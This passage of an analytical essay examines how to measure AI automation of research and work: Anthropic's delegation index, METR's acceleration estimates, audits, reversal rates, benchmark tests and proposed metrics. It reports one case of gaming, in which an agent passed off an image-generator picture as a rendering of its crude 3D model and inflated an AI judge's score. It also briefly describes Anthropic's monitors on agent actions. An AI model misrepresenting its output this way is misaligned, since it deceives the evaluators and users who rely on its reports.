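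The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that lists the tasks involved in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch AI made a similar list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5. The table shows the scale next to Anthropic's results.

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
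|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Occasional look-ups or polishing | The work, as before | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and all the reviewing | |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task | Direct it closely and put the parts together | More than 64% |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
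| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | 0% |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how much people are involved. If a model could run a certain kind of experiment perfectly by itself, but the company required a researcher to approve every result, the work would be at level 4. If the company applied that rule to all its research, the share of work at level 5 would stay at zero however capable its models became. The company could also raise that share the next day, without any change in its models, by no longer having researchers review the results.

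The zero therefore doesn't show that Claude can't work alone. Separate evidence on that point comes from METR, which investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

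Trust also affects the 26%. A researcher who used to give Claude step-by-step instructions and now gives it one general request has moved her work from level 3 to level 4. She may have changed because Claude improved, or because she became less careful. The cut-off between levels can make a gradual change look sudden. If most tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of them into level 4.

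Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. As a check, people could rate a random sample of records from February and August without being told which month each came from. But they could rate only recorded work. A researcher who thinks of a better experiment on the way home may leave no record of it, while an agent's actions are easy to log.

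The list of tasks may go out of date too. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can communicate in other ways. A fixed list would still include that task even if nobody did it any more.

### A share of the work and the speed of the work

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Anthropic's other figures suggest that speed is separate from what the index measures.

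Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is three times the share of R&D that Claude leads. The two figures are compatible because code is only part of research, and Claude can write every line of a program while a researcher directs it closely, which is level 3. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, or 86% of the combined hours.

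Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If this figure and the 80% are based on the same measure of code, people wrote up to 20% of the new total, or up to 1.6 times as much as before. Most of Claude's code would then be code that staff would not otherwise have written by hand.

Research output can grow less than the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that the code had not become worse or wordier, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

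Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. In a newer investigation, published on 5 November, METR came closer to finding one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

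Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the pace, although the top of METR's range is not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

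METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

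Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions.

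### Releases, price changes and outages

In its survey report, METR describes data from broad deployment as plentiful and fairly cheap, but says they usually suffer from selection effects. People choose which work to give to AI, so the delegated work differs from the rest. One way around this is to look for cases where one influence on the decision to delegate changed while the others stayed the same.

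Comparing a firm just before and just after a model's release can reveal a gain in competence, because its staff, rules and work are much the same on both days. But the delegated share is often the wrong measure to watch. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's supplier installs a better system without announcing it, and reliability across jobs now ranges from 0.6 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1. The manager keeps delegating the same 40 jobs, and their average error rate falls from 10% to 8%. Once she notices the improvement, she delegates 50 jobs, and the error rate returns to 10%. An analyst would therefore have to look at the error rate first and the share later.

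Releases also bring publicity, new prices and new default settings, any of which can change how much people delegate. Users may respond slowly, as they may have done with Claude Code.

The method works especially badly inside AI companies, whose staff use new models before the public can. METR's investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

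A price change isolates the effect of cost if the model stays the same. It can also reveal misplaced trust if somebody audits the jobs that people stop delegating. Suppose the price of running the bookkeeping firm's system rises from $5 to $15 a job. The tolerated error rate falls from 20% to 15%, so the manager should drop the jobs that the system gets wrong 15% to 20% of the time, or about 17.5% on average. If an audit finds that the system got 22.5% of the dropped jobs wrong, she had been overrating it by 5 points.

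This test covers only jobs close to the manager's cut-off. It doesn't measure how well the system does the easiest jobs, which she would delegate at either price. Customers can also respond to a price increase by switching to a rival's model, which leaves the share of work done by AI unchanged. If the supplier announces the increase in advance, as Google did for Gemini 4, they can bring work forward.

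Outages and bans remove access without changing the model, so they show how much people's output depends on it. Outages usually give better evidence than bans, because they are accidents and have little to do with the quality of the model's work. But most outages are short, and people can wait for them to end. If the café's invoice system goes down for an afternoon, the owner may enter the invoices the next morning, and her monthly figures will show no effect.

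Bans last longer, but users get around them, as many probably did in Italy. A ban may also follow an incident that has already reduced people's trust. Even a perfect ban would not measure competence directly. If output did not fall, AI might have been adding very little, or people might have worked late to compensate.

### Random assignment

If researchers randomly assign who may use AI, enthusiasm and the choice of work can't explain why one group does better. The difference between the groups measures how much access helps these people on these tasks, but not what the AI can do alone, because a skilled person may correct its errors or ignore its advice. Measuring what the AI can do alone requires a third group of tasks, which it does without help.

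METR has also developed an "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of AI agents with the cost of people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is useful for judging agents that work by themselves but shows little about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative.

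One difficulty is that people may refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did. Another is that the groups affect each other. If half a team's programmers use AI and the other half review their code, the programmers without AI may slow down because they have more to review. AI would then look more useful than it is. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI reduces this problem but requires many more people.

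A firm could also assign trust at random. It would give a random half of its staff a new model and, in a separate random draw, pick half of all staff to be told that they had a new model. The announcement would reach users of both models equally, so any difference in what people delegate after hearing it would be due to what they believe. Differences between the two models' error rates on the same tasks would be due to competence. The drawback is that the firm has to mislead some of its staff, who may not believe its next announcement. Staff may also recognise the new model from its style.

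### Audits and work that people take back

An audit measures competence more directly than any of these comparisons. Experts check a random sample of delegated work and count the errors. In the bookkeeping example, they would find that the system gets 10% of its jobs wrong.

That rate applies only to the jobs the manager chose to delegate. To learn about the rest, the firm could run the system on a sample of the jobs its bookkeepers do, check the output and then discard it. The system would get 35% of them wrong, which would confirm that the manager was mostly right to keep them. If it got only 10% wrong, the firm would be holding back work the AI could do well because of price, rules or distrust.

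Small firms can't audit enough jobs to detect modest changes in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5%, auditors would need to check about 2,500 jobs before the change and 2,500 after it. A firm that delegates 40 jobs a month would take more than five years to reach the first 2,500. A software supplier or trade association could pool jobs from many firms if they all counted errors in the same way.

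Checking everything that AI agents produce quickly becomes impractical. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all. The company relies heavily on automatic checks instead. Mint reports that a monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform examines every action by research and engineering agents before they carry it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

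These figures measure the agents' conduct more than their skill, because the monitors check for dangerous behaviour rather than weak research. The rate of blocked decisions also depends on how strict the monitor is. If Anthropic relaxed its rules, the rate would fall even if the agents behaved as before.

Tracking how often people take work back is easier than running an audit. Firms can count how often staff redo an AI system's work by hand, and how often they stop giving it a kind of task altogether. Both numbers are more useful if people record the reason, because the bookkeeping firm might withdraw ten kinds of job from AI because the results were wrong, the price went up, the insurer objected or the manager read about a fraud elsewhere.

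Reversal rates are too low at first because staff take time to find faults. Suppose staff eventually redo 8% of the jobs they delegate in any month, but find only a quarter of the faults in the first month. At the end of June, the reversal rate would be 2% for June's jobs and higher for January's, so the system would seem to be improving. A fair comparison would use the rates for January's and April's jobs three months after each batch was delegated.

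A falling reversal rate can also mean that staff have stopped reading the work, or that the firm has dismissed the people who could take it back.

### Testing AI on real jobs

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because the testers choose the work, and the AI has to attempt all of it. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

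The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies have since released newer models.

Changes in customers' trust or employers' usage targets could not have produced this rise. Better models explain only part of it, because the testers also gave the newer agents better software. An agent can now open professional programs on a desktop computer, and a second agent criticises its drafts until they pass or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the others. The score therefore measures what an agent can do with a particular set-up and budget.

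The share of work handed to AI could also be much larger than the 15.8% score. A freelance architect might use AI for most of the steps in every project and still have to correct one step each time. The index would count all those projects as failures because it measures whether AI can deliver the whole job alone.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human ratings of older models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge could detect this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

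A similar problem could affect Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. An AI rater that was accurate about February's work might be too generous about August's, which would make progress look faster than it was. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's raters assess how much of the work Claude did rather than how good it was. The Center for AI Safety's judge also ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI rater may correctly detect that a share rose but misjudge by how much.

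Tests like this are much more informative alongside the share of the same kind of work that architects delegate to AI. If architects delegate more while test scores stay the same, the likely causes are price, pressure or trust. If scores rise and delegation does not, something other than competence is probably limiting delegation, or architects haven't yet noticed the improvement.

In a January report on how people used Claude the previous November, Anthropic (2026) measured Claude's success on work that users had chosen themselves. Anthropic had Claude read anonymised transcripts and answer set questions about each one, including how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. Because the report measures autonomy and success separately, an analyst can see whether users gave Claude more autonomy without its results improving.

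Anthropic also used the success rates to adjust its estimates of how much of each occupation Claude can do. If a job consists of two equally important tasks and people use Claude for both, Claude covers 100% of the job by a simple count. But if it succeeds at one task 90% of the time and at the other 30%, the adjusted figure is 60%. Even after the adjustment, Claude seemed proficient in large parts of some occupations, such as data entry.

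However, a transcript does not show what happens after the conversation ends. If Claude writes a plausible contract clause that a court later rejects, the transcript may still look like a success. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks they never try.

In Anthropic's data, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, but in the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety suggests that length is a good guide to difficulty in coding but not across such varied work. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A success rate therefore applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on, just as a delegated share does.

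### Why Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They want companies to use several together because none tracks automation perfectly. Seven of the metrics bear directly on cost, trust or competence.

Two measures concern cost. The first is how a company divides its computing power among activities such as training models, serving customers and running its own research agents. The second is computing's share of all R&D spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from paid researchers but can also rise for other reasons. If a laboratory spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff, computing's share is 60%. If the price of computing then doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to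 75%, even though AI does no more of the research.

Two others show how far a company trusts its AI. A survey would ask what part AI played in major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and what oversight people exercised. A permission list would record which actions AI systems may take and what approval each one needs. A reader of Anthropic's index could use this list to see whether a rule was keeping level 5 at zero. But the written rules may not match practice, because a person who has to approve every action may approve them all without checking them.

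The remaining three metrics concern competence. Companies could report how AI does on tests of research skills, and how it compares with people working alone and with people using AI. They could also record what proportion of AI-generated work has defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. The breakdown matters because a laboratory that checks less will let more defects through even if its AI is as reliable as before. Chan and colleagues rate this last metric among the harder ones to collect, since a company has to track which parts of its work came from AI and agree on what counts as a defect.

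Even all fourteen metrics together could mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that one task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction, could hold back progress while the metrics showed extensive automation. If AI then mastered that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

Companies would also collect most of these numbers themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company about to sell shares might overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the results or collect the data.

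### What to publish beside a delegated share

Most companies won't collect fourteen metrics, but any company that publishes a delegated share could publish six short pieces of information alongside it. The table uses invented figures for the bookkeeping firm.

| What to publish | Example | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 40% of jobs, which bring in 15% of fees | Assuming that many small jobs make up most of the work |
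| Price | $5 a job to run the system and $15 to check its work | Mistaking a price cut for a better system |
| Permission rules | AI may not file tax returns or make payments | Mistaking a rule for a lack of ability |
| Extent of checking | A bookkeeper reads every job, for six minutes on average | Mistaking quick approval for good work |
| Error rate | 10% in a random sample of 300 delegated jobs | Assuming that the AI does well whatever people give it |
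| Reversal rate | Staff redo 4% of jobs by hand within three months | Missing faults that come to light after delivery |
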